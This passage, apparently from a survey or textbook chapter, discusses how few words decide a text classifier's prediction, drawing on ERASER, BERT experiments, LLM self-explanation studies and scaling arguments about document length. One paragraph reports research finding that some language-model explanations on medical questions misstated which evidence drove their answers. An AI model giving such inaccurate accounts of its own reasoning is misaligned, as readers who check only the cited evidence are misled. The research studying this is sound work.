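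Another approach is to ask people which parts of a document support its label. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collects seven data sets with such rationales. Their average document length ranges from 16 tokens for pairs of sentences to 4,761 for articles about clinical trials.

For each clinical article, the model has to say whether one treatment significantly increased, significantly decreased or did not significantly change a particular outcome, compared with another treatment. A single reported result can settle this, and pages of results about other outcomes are irrelevant. The sufficient passage may therefore be a tiny share of the article. Removing it should affect the prediction more than removing one sentence of praise from a film review, unless the article states the result twice. The same should hold when the label is whether a contract contains a certain clause.

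The film reviews in ERASER average 774 tokens. Modarressi and colleagues trained BERT on only the words people had marked in them, then did the same with an equal number of words chosen by other methods.

| Text used for training and testing | Accuracy on film reviews |
|---|---|
| Full review | 93.3% |
| Words marked by people | 96.7% |
| Words with the highest gradient scores | 92.3% |
| Words that got the most attention from all tokens | 78.5% |
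| Words that got the most attention from the start marker | 70.3% |

Using only the marked words cut computation by a factor of 3.7, so they probably made up between a quarter and a third of the text. People marked these words as support for a label they already knew, and this one-sided selection may have made the task easier than it really is. The gain of 3.4 points therefore doesn't establish that the rest of the review only confuses BERT. The test set is also small, with 200 reviews, so the gain amounts to about seven reviews.

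The last two rows are easier to interpret. Words that get a lot of attention can be poor evidence of the label, even though token-dropping models such as PoWER-BERT use attention to choose which tokens to keep. This can work for PoWER-BERT because it drops tokens after attention has mixed their information into the others, whereas BERT here never saw the unselected words.

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, asked whether human rationales with good sufficiency scores are also useful for training. They used six collections of sentences and sentence pairs, and four transformers with 110 to 160 million parameters. They first trained the models to recognise which tokens people had marked, and success at this was unrelated to the sufficiency scores. They then trained classifiers to direct their attention to the marked tokens, which raised average performance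 in only six to eight of 14 tests, depending on the model. The clearest gain came when BERT classified arguments about unfamiliar topics, where its F1 score rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics.

BERT and GPT-Neo did worse on sentences whose marked words were highly sufficient, though Kamp and colleagues had expected the models to do best on these. The researchers suggest that the sufficiency score mostly captures how the surrounding words interfere with the marked ones.

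The formula probably explains part of this result. The score is the probability of the *true* label given the full sentence, minus its probability given only the marked words. If a model gives the true label a probability of 0.2 on the full sentence, the score can't be worse than 0.2, even if the marked words are useless. A very bad score is possible only if the model was confident and right on the full sentence, so sentences with bad scores will tend to be ones that the model classified correctly.

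### Language models that name their own deciding words

A large language model can classify a review from a written instruction and, if prompted, list the words that mattered. Those words may not be the ones that affected its answer, so they need the same tests as words chosen by any other method.

In *Monetizing Currency Pair Sentiments through LLM Explainability*, Limonad, Fournier and colleagues (2024) built such a test into their method. A language model takes a news item and its sentiment label and picks the $k$ words that best support the label. A separate sentiment classifier then labels the item from those words alone. If the classifier's label changes, the method tells the language model that its choice failed and has it try again, up to a fixed number of attempts. They call a set of words that passes "$k$-sufficient", which is baseline sufficiency with a chosen size.

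They used three language models, including GPT-4, on 2,291 news items about currencies. They report how the words affected forecasts of exchange rates, but not how often the first attempt passed. The first attempt is the informative one, because retrying turns the test into a search for an answer that passes. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of passing, at least one of five would pass 97% of the time. The language model is also explaining another classifier's label, so a pass doesn't show whether it can identify the reasons for its own answers.

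In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) did test models on their own answers. They used the ERASER film reviews and a collection of sentence pairs with ten LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, ranging from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Each model classified a text, rewrote it with as few changes as possible to try to flip its own label, and then classified the new version.

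Larger models succeeded much more often (correlation 0.87), and each doubling in size was associated with a gain of 12 percentage points. Going from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters takes about six doublings, so on this estimate the largest models would succeed over 70 points more often than the smallest. Larger models also made more of their changes within the passages that people had marked as evidence (correlation 0.78).

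In one version of the test, the model had to name the key evidence for its label and then edit that evidence. The edits matched the human markings better and changed less of the text, but they flipped the label less often. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that the instruction made the explanations look better without making them more faithful. That may be right, but a smaller edit is also less likely to flip a label, even if it changes the right words. Separating the two effects would require comparing edits of equal size.

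These rewrites don't give the size of a sufficient set. To measure that, one would have to mask every word except those the model named and have it classify the review again.

Other studies disagree about how far to trust such explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gave a model's explanations to other models, which then predicted its behaviour on similar inputs. The explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Very weak models gave less useful explanations, but above a modest level of ability, larger models did not reliably give better ones. This need not contradict the strong trend that Kalyvas and colleagues found, because they included very small models and tested a different skill, flipping the model's own label.

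An explanation can improve predictions on average and still be wrong about particular evidence. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton (2025) used a second language model to change one concept at a time in a question, such as a detail about a patient, and measured the effect on the answer. On medical questions, some explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer. This is a particular concern when a label depends on a single passage, because a reader may check only the passage the model cites.

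*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to improve explanations through training. An attribution method picks the most influential word, and the researchers build example explanations around it. A model trained this way may also learn the attribution method's mistakes. If that method is leave-one-out, for instance, the model could learn to overlook interchangeable words of praise.

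### Does a longer document need more words?

The answer depends partly on what happens to the hidden words. In the linear classifier from the first section, *superb* has a weight of 4 and the classifier subtracts 3.5. If hidden words count as zero, *superb* is enough on its own to decide the prediction in a text of any length. Adding more text can't make the minimum sufficient set larger, because the old set still works.

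Now suppose we replace each hidden word with a random word whose weight is +1 or −1. The replacements mostly cancel out, but the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of their number. To keep the label in at least 90% of cases, a 231-word review needs six words as strong as *superb*. A text of 4,761 words, the average number of tokens in ERASER's clinical articles, needs 23. The longer text has about 20 times as many words but needs only about four times as many strong ones, so the share of words needed falls.

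The token-dropping models show a similar pattern. SST-2 sentences average 25 tokens and IMDB reviews 264, and both tasks involve classifying an opinion as positive or negative.

| Model | Tokens per layer, sentences | Tokens per layer, full reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Transkimmer | about 16 (63%) | about 98 (37%) |
| AdapLeR | about 17 (67%) | about 82 (31%) |

For texts about ten times as long, the models processed five to six times as many tokens per layer. This evidence is indirect because the figures include early layers that still process nearly every token, and because the loss of accuracy differed between the two collections. A direct test would use the same classifier to search for the smallest sufficient sets in short and long reviews, which none of the experiments described here does.

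Studies that truncate long reviews address a different question from how few words decide a prediction. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019) got the best results on IMDB by keeping the first 128 and last 382 tokens of longer reviews. *Exploiting Rich Textual User-Product Context for Improving Sentiment Analysis* (2022) used Longformer, a transformer for long texts, which could take up to 2,048 tokens. With limits of 128 and 256 tokens, which shortened 96.3% and 68.7% of the IMDB reviews, accuracy was about 40% below its best. On Yelp, where reviews are shorter, limits that shortened 63.7% and 29.3% of them reduced accuracy by only about 10% and 5%.

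So more than a hundred words can be too few if they are the wrong ones. Cutting a review after a fixed number of tokens often removes the ending, where many reviewers put their verdict. Choosing whole sentences from anywhere in the document avoids this. *Improving the Efficiency of Long Document Classification using Sentence Ranking Approach* (2025) ranks sentences by TF-IDF, which favours words frequent in one text but rare in others, and reports that the top sentences can preserve classification performance. The ranking doesn't use the label, so it can't select sentences from a mixed review because they support one side.

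Language models often need little context to predict the next word, which is a different task from classification. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on texts of up to 7,000 tokens. They started with only the last 32 tokens and added earlier ones until the model confidently predicted the actual next word. In 75% to 80% of cases, the model needed no more than the last 96 tokens. They included only words that the model had predicted correctly from the full context, which probably favours easy ones. Many more cases needed a long context when they required the probabilities of all possible next words to stay close to those from the full context.

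This result doesn't carry over directly to classification. When a language model classifies a review, the label is the next word it predicts, but the evidence can be anywhere in the review. The label is therefore likely to be among the minority of words that are hard to predict without a long context.

Length also makes the deciding words harder to find, though less than one might expect. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, studied how many masked copies of an input LIME and similar methods need. If only $k$ of $d$ words matter, identifying them takes

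$$H=\log_2\binom{d}{k}$$

bits of information. For ten words this is about 56 bits in a 231-word review and about 100 bits in a text of 4,761 words. If each masked run supplied half a bit, the review would need at least 113 runs and the long text about 201. With too few runs, no method can reliably identify the right words, however clever it is. In their experiments, procedures like those of LIME and Kernel SHAP sometimes failed even when the number of runs was theoretically sufficient.

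The calculation assumes that only a few words matter and that their effects roughly add up. In a long review that repeats its verdict, dozens of words may each matter a little, and many can replace one another. So there may be no single set of ten words to identify, even if many sets of ten would each preserve the label.
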